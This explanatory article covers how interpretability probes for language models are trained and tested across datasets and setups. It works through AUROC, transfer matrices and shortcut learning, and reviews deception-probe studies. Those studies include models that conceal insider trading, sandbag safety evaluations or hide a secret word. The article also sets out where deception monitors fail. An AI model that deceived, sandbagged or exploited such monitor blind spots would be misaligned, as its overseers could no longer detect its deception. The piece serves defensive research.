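# Testing interpretability probes across environments and inference setups

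## What a probe is, and what a test in one setting leaves open

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a neural network's internal state, such as whether a statement is true, whether the network's answer is a lie, or whether a user's request is harmful. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted probes to every layer of several image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many locations, since each one takes a reading without changing the network.

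Researchers have since applied the method to large language models, partly for safety reasons. A model that deceives its users may produce text that looks harmless, so a monitor that reads only the text can miss the deception. A probe on the model's internal state might detect it. But a probe learns from labelled examples that usually come from one dataset, one way of prompting and one version of a model, and the people who rely on it later will run it in a different setting.

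### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through layers. It computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 activations, and anyone training a probe has to decide which to use.

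Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used the final token of each statement. In this kind of model, each position draws only on the text up to that point, so only the last position has access to the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose the position by experiment. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and stored its activations. They then ran it on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replacing one activation at a time with its stored counterpart, a method called patching. For each swap, they recorded how far the model's verdict moved from "false" towards "true". One group of influential activations was over the last word of the statement and the punctuation after it.

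The layer matters as much as the position. Poulis and colleagues found that probes separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly from the early layers on, but could tell true from false arithmetic statements only much deeper in the network.

### The linear probe

Most probes are linear. A linear probe consists of a weight vector **w**, with one weight for each number in the activation **h**, and a single offset b. It computes the probability that the label y is 1 (say, that the answer is a lie) as

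p(y = 1 | **h**) = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot product **w** · **h** multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ then maps **w** · **h** + b to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if the activation had only two numbers, **h** = (2, 1), with **w** = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, then **w** · **h** + b would be 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82.

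Training adjusts **w** and b until the probabilities fit the labels of the training examples, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The vector **w** is a direction in the space of activations, so researchers speak of a "truth direction" or a "deception direction". Poulis and colleagues used a variant that subtracts the average activation first and drops the offset. Marks and Tegmark also tried a version without fitting, in which **w** is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones.

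Researchers then score the probe on examples kept out of training. Poulis and colleagues, for instance, had 1,594 statements about cities. They trained the probe on 1,116 and tested it on the other 478. All 1,594 statements came from the same template.

### AUROC, thresholds and false positives

The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, and a small case can be worked out by hand. Suppose a probe gives two lies the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. That makes four pairs of a lie and an honest answer:

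- 0.9 against 0.6: the lie scores higher
- 0.9 against 0.2: the lie scores higher
- 0.4 against 0.6: the honest answer scores higher
- 0.4 against 0.2: the lie scores higher

The probe orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair counts as half correct. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would give 0.5. A value clearly below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the two classes the wrong way round. When this happens on data from a new setting, it is called inverted transfer.

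To use a probe as an alarm, an operator also needs a threshold, the score above which the probe flags an answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe in the example flags the answers that scored 0.9 and 0.6. It catches one of the two lies, and its false positive rate, the share of negative examples it flags, is 50%. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct across several deception datasets. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. A false positive rate of 1% would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million honest responses.

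AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can hide a serious practical failure. If a change of setting halved all four scores above, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but the probe would flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

### How a shortcut earns a perfect score

Suppose a researcher wants to build a lie detector and collects 1,000 answers from a model. Half are generated with the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) "Answer honestly", and half with "Deceive the user". The model follows the instruction every time.

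| System prompt | Model tells the truth | Model lies |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer honestly" | 500 answers | none |
| "Deceive the user" | none | 500 answers |

A probe trained on these answers might detect lying, or it might detect only the presence of the word "deceive" in the prompt. Held-out answers fall into the same two filled cells, so both kinds of probe get an AUROC of 1, and holding out more answers won't distinguish them.

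Only data from the two empty cells, honest prompts with lies and deceptive prompts with truths, can distinguish the lie probe from the prompt probe. If the researcher adds truthful answers under the deceptive prompt and compares them with the lies there, the lie probe still scores 1, but the prompt probe drops to 0.5 because its output is the same for every answer. On a test set containing only the two empty cells, the prompt probe would get every pair wrong and score 0.

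A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not the property of interest. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many known failures of deep learning result from models relying on shortcuts. Probes are as exposed to this problem as any other classifier, despite their small size.

The invented dataset is close to real ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The system prompt alone perfectly predicted which answers were false. They then placed both the true and the false answer under the same role prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, one existing probe fell from an AUROC of 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328. A probe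 whose training data had paired truthful and dishonest answers under identical prompts fell only from 0.906 to 0.901. The large drops could have causes other than reliance on the prompt. Under the role prompt, a truthful answer is also one the model is unlikely to give, and it goes against the instruction, so a probe that had learned either of those features would fail too.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) used a dataset whose "deceptive" half differed from the honest half only in its system prompt. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers were correct, meaning that the model was told to lie but did not. A lie detector should score those answers lower than real lies, but for Gemma 3 27B the AUROC was 1.000 on the real lies and 0.998 on the correct answers. Kumar notes that the probe may be detecting an intention to deceive or may just be classifying prompts,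 and this dataset cannot distinguish between the two.

A probe can respond to a shortcut as well as to the property itself. Klein (2026) gives a short argument for this in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. The target T and another attribute N are each either 0 or 1. One probe outputs T, and another outputs T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the second probe gives positive examples a score of 1 or 1.5 and negative examples a score of 0 or 0.5. Every positive still outranks every negative, so both probes have an AUROC of 1, even though the second probe's score also depends on N.

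Klein measured how large this effect can be by training probes to detect whether restaurant reviewers liked the service, using data in which their opinions of the food and service matched 90% of the time. Among probes for Qwen2.5-7B with statistically equivalent AUROCs, edits that changed only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the two service classes. When food and service were uncorrelated in the training data, the shift for the near-best probes fell to between 2% and 28%. Most of the reliance on opinions of the food therefore came from the training examples. This is a reason to expect similar reliance on the wrong attribute in any dataset where a convenient instruction produces the labels.

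### Three claims behind one number

A probe's high score on held-out examples can seem to show that the label is decodable in this setting, that the same direction carries it in other settings, and that the model uses it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The held-out test measures only whether a probe can decode the information. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers still reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model and its training data. Control tasks and text-only baselines help to separate these influences. A low score does not prove that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe can miss structure that a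 more flexible one recovers.

A transfer test checks the claim about other settings. The researcher keeps **w** and b fixed, collects activations in a new setting, and scores them with the same probe. A transfer matrix records the results for many pairs of settings. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements negated with "not". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. They traced this to a direction that separates true from false one way in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones. The problem went away in the middle layers.

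Marks and Tegmark had already found one feature that reverses this way. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of plain statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the model assigned to the text. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63. For example, the most likely word after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. A probe that had learned probability would therefore seem to detect truth on plain statements but would invert on negated ones.

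Success in a new setting rules out shortcuts that are absent there, but not shortcuts common to both settings. For example, if two deception datasets both rely on a "deceive the user" prompt, a probe can score well on both by detecting the prompt rather than deception. Failure in a new setting shows that the probe's direction does not carry over, but another direction may still work. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements that count over two cities and tested it on statements that count over five, where it scored 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82 there, so the label was decodable along a different direction.

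A transfer test cannot establish that the model uses the property. The probe reads activations that the model has already computed, and the test doesn't change what later layers do with them. A feature could be present in every setting tested and still have no effect on the output. Testing for an effect requires intervening in the computation, by patching activations or removing the feature, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

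The results of such interventions often don't match probe scores. Belinkov describes an experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who repeatedly trained linear probes for grammatical properties and projected out of the representation whatever the probes had found. Removing properties with high probe scores did not always cause a large drop in the model's performance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions for vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations over the objects, but patching those activations no longer changed the answer. In middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little. Marks and Tegmark found that probes built from a difference of averages transferred about as well as other kinds, but their directions had more influence on the model's outputs.

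To explain a model's behaviour with a probe, we need evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. A probe that serves only as an alarm for lying doesn't need that evidence, but it must meet the strict transfer requirement that its score track lying in every setting where the alarm will run.

### What can change between training and testing

"Another setting" can mean at least three things. The environment is the dataset, task or agent setting that supplies the labelled examples, such as statements about cities or a simulated trading desk where the model conceals insider trading. The training regime is the fine-tuning, distillation (training on another model's outputs) or reinforcement learning that the probed model has been through. The inference setup is how the model runs when researchers collect its activations: the prompt and system instructions, whether it reasons step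 by step before answering, how it picks each word, how long the context is, and who wrote the text. A condition is one combination of the three.

A new environment can disturb a probe by changing which features accompany the label. Further training can disturb it by changing the weights that produce the activations, so the activations for the same text may be in a different position relative to the probe's weight vector **w**. A probe also works only on activations of the same length as **w**, so one with 4,096 weights cannot be applied to Gemma-2-9b-it, whose activations have 3,584 numbers. Tests that reuse a probe directly therefore compare versions of a model with the same architecture, usually ones trained from the same starting model.

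Seemingly trivial changes in the inference setup can affect probes. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the directions of probes trained on the resulting activations were almost at right angles to those of probes trained on the bare statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of instructions used for the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance.

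Experiments often change more than one of the three at a time. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes probes trained on data in which a model follows instructions to deceive. To see whether such probes work when nobody asks for deception, the researchers fine-tuned two models to give wrong answers to harmful mathematical questions with no system prompt. This setup is closer to the case people worry about, but it changes both the weights and the instructions, so a poor score would not show which change caused it.

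### Text the model wrote and text supplied to it

Who wrote the text is the easiest part of the inference setup to overlook. A model computes activations for any text it processes, whether or not it generated that text. Researchers call text on-policy when the probed model generated it. They can also supply the text themselves, for instance by prefilling, which means writing the model's reply for it and recording activations as the model processes it.

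When researchers supply the text a model reads, they can present the same sentence with and without a "not", or a true and a false answer to the same question, and know the label in advance. But a supplied false sentence may not count as a lie by the model, which might never have said it. Von Klinski and colleagues raise this problem about an earlier study of role-play that placed false statements in the user's turn, and they built their own dataset from answers the models had generated. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) similarly argues for using on-policy data (text generated by the model being interpreted) to train models that interpret activations, because it should be closer to what the model is representing and it matches how the tool will later run. The gain was small, from 0.244 to 0.274 on the benchmark used.

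The two aims can also conflict. Von Klinski and colleagues wanted a true and a false answer under the same role prompt, but the model in that role would have given the false one, so they had to prefill the true one. Using the same prompt for both answers removed the prompt as a clue, but it made the likelihood of the text a new clue, which pointed the opposite way.

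## How a transfer matrix is built and read

A transfer matrix collects many transfer tests in one table. Rows are training conditions and columns are test conditions, so cell M[i, j] holds the score of a probe trained on condition i and tested on condition j. An ordinary held-out test gives a diagonal cell, M[i, i]. With n conditions there are n probes and n² scores, so six conditions give 36 scores, 30 of them off the diagonal.

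### Filling in the table

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, describe their method fully enough to serve as an example. They had two models reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and film recommendations. They then copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the prompt asked for the answer alone. If that run answered correctly, they labelled the activation positive. Their probes predicted this label, and they built a 25×25 matrix for each model. The general procedure has five steps:

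1. Fix the model, a rule for choosing the layer, and a way of turning many tokens into examples. Mehrafarin and Konstas report layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B for every task and treat each token as its own example. Other researchers take the last token or average over the response.
2. Split each condition by group. The 9,120 questions gave 1.77 million activations per layer for Llama, and activations from one chain of reasoning resemble each other. All activations from a question therefore went into the same fold. Otherwise a probe can score well on the diagonal by recognising a chain it has already seen. If two conditions share questions, each question must also be on the same side of the split in both.
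3. Fit one probe per row, including any preprocessing. If the researcher standardises activations, the mean and standard deviation come from the training examples, and the same values apply in every column.
4. Choose the remaining settings on training data only. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried eight strengths for the penalty on large weights and picked one by cross-validation inside the training folds.
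5. Score every column with the same probe, without refitting. The diagonal cell uses the groups kept out of training.

For Llama, the diagonal cells averaged 0.836 and the off-diagonal cells 0.663. The two averages come from slightly different probes, because Mehrafarin and Konstas refitted each probe on all of its task's questions before testing it on other tasks. This gave the off-diagonal probes about a quarter more training data, which if anything makes the gap look smaller.

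The fourth step is easy to break without noticing. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on true and false statements of five kinds, from definitions to ethics. They chose the layer, the type of probe and the pooling method by comparing cross-domain scores on those same five datasets. The off-diagonal scores among the five are therefore somewhat inflated, though their tests on other datasets don't have this problem.

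The layer rule could also cause a transfer failure by itself if the best layer for the training condition is a poor one for the test condition. Kumar checked this for deception probes on two Gemma 3 models. He scored each probe at its own best layer, applied the same weights at the target's best layer, and then retrained on the source data at the target's best layer. Retraining lowered the average score slightly, by 0.048 for the 12B model and 0.028 for the 27B model, which suggests that layer choice was not the main cause of failure. The exact sizes of these drops are doubtful because the averages in this analysis don't match the printed matrices. The six off-diagonal cells for the 12B model average 0.575, but the summary gives 0.711.

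### A worked example

The following matrix is invented. A, B and C are three conditions, and each score is an AUROC.

| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.99 |

The diagonal averages 0.973, so all three probes look excellent in their own conditions. The off-diagonal cells average 0.61, and the worst is 0.30.

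The probe trained on B scores 0.90 on A, but the probe trained on A scores only 0.62 on B. This could happen if lies in A always came with a certain prompt wording and lies in B did not. The probe trained on A would then learn mostly the wording, which wouldn't help on B, while the probe trained on B would have to learn something closer to lying, which would also work on A.

Asymmetry of this kind is common in real data, even between very similar datasets. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained probes to predict how many tokens a model still had to write. One of their datasets asked the model to count up, and another asked it to count down. They compared each probe with a baseline that always guesses the test set's median. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on counting up was off by 99 tokens on average when tested on counting down, compared with 118 for the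 baseline. In the opposite direction, the probe's error was 184 tokens, far worse than the baseline. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) found a milder asymmetry in a vision model. The correlation between probe output and target was 0.381 when transferring one way between two artificial image worlds drawn in different styles, and 0.533 the other way.

The cell from A to C is inverted. Multiplying the probe's scores by −1 would reverse the order of every pair and raise the AUROC from 0.30 to 0.70, but an operator can't detect the inversion without labels from C, because the scores alone don't show which end contains the lies. The operator would also need to know which inputs came from C, since flipping the probe everywhere would lower its AUROC on A from 0.97 to 0.03. Anyone with enough labelled examples to establish that the probe inverts on C could instead train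 a new probe there, which scores 0.99 in this matrix.

### What each summary leaves out

The off-diagonal mean of 0.61 combines very different probes. Off the diagonal, row A averages 0.46 and row B averages 0.805. In column C, the inverted 0.30 and the useful 0.71 average to about 0.5, the same as two probes at chance. The mean also depends on which conditions the researcher included. Mehrafarin and Konstas sorted their tasks into six types of reasoning, and for Llama, transfer averaged 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. The overall mean was 0.663, close to the different-type average, because 508 of the 600 pairs were of different types. More closely related tasks would have given a higher mean with equally good probes.

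The worst cell matters to someone who needs a monitor to work everywhere, but it doesn't show whether the failure is isolated or typical. It also tends to get worse as the matrix grows, because more cells mean more chances for an extreme value, including one caused by noise.

The gap to the diagonal, M[i, i] − M[i, j], measures how much a probe's score on its own held-out data overstates its performance elsewhere. From A to C, the gap is 0.97 − 0.30 = 0.67. A small gap does not make a probe robust, because a weak probe can have one too. For example, a probe that scores 0.60 on its own held-out data and 0.58 elsewhere has a gap of only 0.02.

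The gap to a probe trained on the target, M[j, j] − M[i, j], measures how much performance we would gain by training on labelled data from the target condition. From A to C it is 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69. The average of this gap over a whole matrix equals that of the gap to the diagonal, so the two differ only for particular cells, rows or columns. If the target-trained probe is also poor, the gap is small even though the transferred probe is useless. If the target-trained probe relies on a shortcut in its own condition, part of the gap is performance that a probe reading only the property of interest could never reach.

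### Low columns and low rows

When most probes do badly in one column, the test condition may simply be hard. The column's diagonal cell helps check this because it shows how well a probe trained on that condition does. For Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the hardest targets in Mehrafarin and Konstas's matrix was Causal Judgement, a set of questions about what caused an event. Even a probe trained on that task scored only 0.52, so the other probes' low scores there are little evidence of how well they transfer. For Llama, one of the hardest targets was Multistep Arithmetic, but the task's own probe scored 0.88. A linear probe could read the label on that task, so the other probes must have learned directions that didn't work for it.

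Raw scores can also be on different scales in different columns. In the experiment by Merzouk and colleagues, a probe trained on a mixed set of reasoning problems was off by 108 tokens on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and by 133 tokens on MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions). Guessing GSM8K's median every time would have given an error of only 70 tokens, so the probe did worse than that guess. Guessing MMLU-Pro's median would have given an error of 172 tokens, so the probe had learned something that carried over to that dataset.

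Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a general method. The floor is the score that simple inputs already allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the available range that a probe recovers is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for the studies' total precision, scoring the probe by R², the share of the target's variance that it explains. When the data changed so that sampling noise dominated, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and the model's own prediction error rose more than tenfold. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share recovered was therefore (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 before the change and (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 after it. The new data contained less information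 about the target, and the probe recovered about the same share of it as before. The lower R² and higher error had made it look as if the model's internal representation had broken down.

The ceiling is rarely known for language models, but anyone with the text can estimate a floor. Garg estimated one for Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, using a classifier whose only inputs were short runs of characters and words. Its accuracy was 0.97 to 0.99 on two datasets that compare the sizes of numbers, so a high diagonal score there is weak evidence about the model. When Garg trained it on those two datasets and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. The off-diagonal score is much better evidence here than the diagonal one, because the wording that predicts the answer in the number datasets doesn't help with the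 translations.

A low row, by contrast, may mean that the training set is too small, or so narrow that a probe can fit it with a feature that works nowhere else. The counting tasks are extremely narrow because the prompt alone fixes how long the answer will be. Across three models, probes trained on counting beat the target's baseline in 2 of 28 off-diagonal cells, both from counting up to counting down. Probes trained on natural-language tasks did so in 29 of 44. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's matrix, the three arithmetic tasks were the weakest sources for Llama. Size was probably not the problem, since one of them, GSM8K, had 1,319 questions, while most of the other tasks in the matrix had 250.

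When every score in a row is low, another direction may still work across the conditions. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on statements made under an instruction to play a dishonest person, where a true statement counted as the lie. This probe had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on their five sets of ordinary true and false statements. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each.

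### Crossing two factors

If each environment has its own inference setup, both the environment and the setup differ between training and testing in every off-diagonal cell. A crossed design avoids this by running every environment under every setup. For example, three environments and two setups, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, make six conditions and 36 cells. The cells fall into four blocks, depending on whether the environment, the setup, both or neither differs between training and testing. The scores here are again invented.

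| What differs | Number of cells | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the diagonal) | 6 | 0.97 |
| Setup only | 6 | 0.92 |
| Environment only | 12 | 0.75 |
| Both | 12 | 0.58 |

Each condition has one partner with the same environment and a different setup, which gives six cells. It also has two partners with the same setup and a different environment, and two that differ in both, which gives twelve cells for each type. Performance drops by 0.05 from the diagonal to the setup-only cells and by 0.22 from the diagonal to the environment-only cells, so changing the environment hurts transfer much more here than switching the reasoning mode.

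If the two costs simply added up, changing both would give 0.97 − 0.05 − 0.22 = 0.70. The actual figure is 0.58, so it is tempting to conclude that the two changes make each other worse. But equal steps in AUROC don't stand for equal changes in how well a probe separates the classes, because the scale is compressed near 1. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

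AUROC = Φ(s / √2),

where s is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The four blocks then have separations of about 2.66, 1.99, 0.95 and 0.29. Changing the setup costs 0.67 and changing the environment costs 1.71, which predicts 0.28 for both, almost exactly what the last block shows. The apparent interaction came from the scale.

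*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) includes a crossed transfer matrix. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word without saying it, using five different secret words. They varied whether the model also learned to refuse direct questions and whether half of its training data was ordinary chat, then collected activations under four ways of prompting. They trained a probe to identify the secret word in each of the resulting 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 conditions and tested it in all 16, which gives a matrix of 256 cells. They report that the probes transferred to many of the other conditions.

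The blocks matter here because each fine-tuned copy of the model had learned only one word, so a probe could identify the word from some unrelated peculiarity of that copy. The researchers raise this concern about their main probes, which were over 98% accurate but were tested on examples from the same copies they were trained on. The 48 cells that change only the prompt can't rule this out, because they also use the same copies for training and testing. Cells that change the fine-tuning use different copies, so good scores there are evidence that the probe detects something the copies share, such as the word itself.

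### Leaving one environment out

Researchers often want to know whether a probe trained on several environments will work in a new one. Leave-one-environment-out testing imitates this by training a probe on every environment except one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating until each environment has been left out once. With n environments, this gives n scores instead of the n² in a full transfer matrix.

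*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied the method, already established in research on domain generalisation, to probes that detect malicious prompts, and called it "leave-one-dataset-out". Fomin assembled 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, and merged two that used identical system prompts so that the probe wouldn't train on data closely related to its test set. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, and 0.912 when each test dataset was excluded from training. For six datasets with official test sets, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 percentage points.

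Six of the 17 datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a probe could classify those prompts correctly by using features that identify the dataset. A pairwise matrix can't include these eleven datasets, because fitting a two-class probe and computing an AUROC both require examples of both classes. Leave-one-out testing can still include them in the training data. Fomin reports accuracy for each dataset and a single AUROC for all the held-out predictions pooled.

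A different probe scores each held-out dataset, which complicates pooling the scores. *Latent Undertow* (2026) used the same method on 29 datasets. For one type of nonlinear probe, the AUROC averaged 0.844 when computed separately for each dataset but was 0.747 when pooled. The probes ranked examples reasonably well within each dataset, but their scores were on different scales, which can account for some of the drop in a pooled figure. The choice of held-out dataset also mattered far more than the type of probe. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 across the folds of ordinary cross-validation.

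The pairwise matrix and the leave-one-out test each provide information that the other doesn't. In the invented 3×3 example, a probe trained on A and B together might score 0.85 on C, better than the 0.30 and 0.71 of the separate probes, because a feature that works only in A would no longer fit all the training data. The pairwise scores aren't enough to predict this improvement. If the combined probe instead scored 0.50, the matrix would show that the data from A was lowering its score, which the leave-one-out result alone would not reveal.

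Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on every domain they tested it on, so this is neither kind of test. The result is evidence that a widely shared direction exists, but a probe trained without the target domain might still miss it.

### Probe directions and transfer scores

A cheaper comparison between two probes looks only at their weight vectors. The cosine similarity of **u** and **v** is

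cos(**u**, **v**) = **u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖),

where ‖**u**‖ is the length of **u**. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. *No Answer Needed* (2025), which probes models for whether they will answer a question correctly, reports cosines between its probes alongside its transfer scores. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) plots the gap to the target-trained probe against the cosine. One limitation is clear before any experiment. The cosine between probes A and B is the same in both directions, so it can't account for both the 0.62 and the 0.90 in the invented matrix.

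The cosine between two probes doesn't determine how well they transfer, and transfer accuracy doesn't determine the cosine. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, and both are 1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, with a cosine of 0, but each separates the classes perfectly. Poulis and colleagues found that a short question before a statement turned the probe's direction by almost 90 degrees, but this doesn't prove that either probe would fail on the other's data.

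Now suppose only the first number depends on the label, and the second is noise with a standard deviation of 100. The probe (1, 0) is still perfect. The probe (1, 0.1) has a cosine of 0.995 with the first, but its score is 1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, so its AUROC is only about 0.56. A probe could easily learn that small weight in a training condition where the second number hardly varied.

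The ordinary cosine fails in both examples because it ignores how activations vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues instead used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

cos_Σ(**u**, **v**) = **u**ᵀΣ**v** / (√(**u**ᵀΣ**u**) √(**v**ᵀΣ**v**)).

In the first example this rises from 0 to 1, and in the second it falls from 0.995 to 0.10. In their truth experiments, a linear fit on the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variance in transfer AUROC, while a linear fit on the weighted version explained 98%. Their activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied in fewer than 100 effective dimensions, so most of what the ordinary cosine compared had little influence on the scores.

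A follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), tested the relationship on 24 datasets, including gender classification and general language tasks. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variance in every condition tested, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The paper also derives why the relationship holds. With balanced classes and a target-trained probe that separates them very well, the weighted cosine between that probe and a transferred one is close to s / √(4 + s²), where s is the transferred probe's separation on the test data. AUROC is Φ(s / √2), as above. Both curves are steep near zero and flatten at the ends, so one plotted against the other is nearly a straight line. For the noisy example, where s is 0.2, the formulas give a weighted cosine of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.56.

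The relationship weakens when these assumptions fail. It explained 79% of the variance when the target probe was a difference of averages, and 84% in simulations with unbalanced classes.

The weights of a fitted probe are also less stable than its scores. Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted each probe five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the questions. The AUROC barely changed between folds, but for Llama the two least similar weight vectors typically had a cosine of 0.82, even though they shared most of their training data. The difference between the class averages was much steadier, with a cosine of 0.99. A classifier's weights also cancel noise, and different sets of weights can do this about equally well. Two probes from different conditions with a cosine of 0.8 may therefore be as similar as two fits to the same condition.

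Computing the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on the target condition, and therefore labels from that condition. Anyone with those labels can score the old probe on them directly, so the weighted cosine is more useful for explaining a transfer matrix than for avoiding the work of filling one in.

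## Tests across datasets: deception and lying

Research on deception probes started with an encouraging transfer result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two simple datasets. One consisted of instruction pairs, in which the model processed the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. The other consisted of short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

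Tests of this kind produced the AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and the 95–99% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat. These were already tests across datasets, covering roughly one row of a transfer matrix. Later studies have tested many more pairs of training and test datasets, and many of the scores are far lower.

### Changing the topic and changing the kind of lie

The difficulty of a transfer test depends on what changes between the two datasets. *Rift* (2026) collected honest answers and lies about 12 facts each from geography, science and history. It trained a probe on each subject and tested it on the other two, and every AUROC was 1.0. But every lie came from the same "Let's play a fiction game" template, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that a probe that had learned only the template would also score 1.0 on every test.

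Kumar changed the kind of deception instead. He used Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and built three datasets:

- **Instructed lies:** 1,000 factual questions, each answered once under a prompt to be honest and once under a prompt to give a false answer.
- **Role-play:** 1,000 conversations in which a character has to deceive someone.
- **Belief contradictions:** 1,000 examples from the MASK benchmark in which the model's answer contradicts what it appears to believe.

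He also planned a sandbagging dataset, but at most one example per model passed his filters. The probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the last token of the response.

All twelve diagonal cells were between 0.98 and 1.00. The off-diagonal cells were as follows.

| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
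| Instructed lies → belief contradictions | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → belief contradictions | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Belief contradictions → instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Belief contradictions → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
| Mean of the six | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

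The role-play probes transferred best, perhaps because their training scenarios were more varied. The probes trained on belief contradictions failed on role-play at every model size. Several scores were below chance, including the 0.147 for the largest model.

Kumar concludes that types of deception become more separate as models grow. But average transfer improves slightly up to 12B and drops only at 27B. Nearly two thirds of that drop comes from one cell, instructed lies to belief contradictions, which fell from 0.753 to 0.147. Without this cell, the four models' means would be 0.59, 0.61, 0.54 and 0.47, which looks more like a decline. Four models from one family are too few to establish a trend that depends on whether one of six cells is included.

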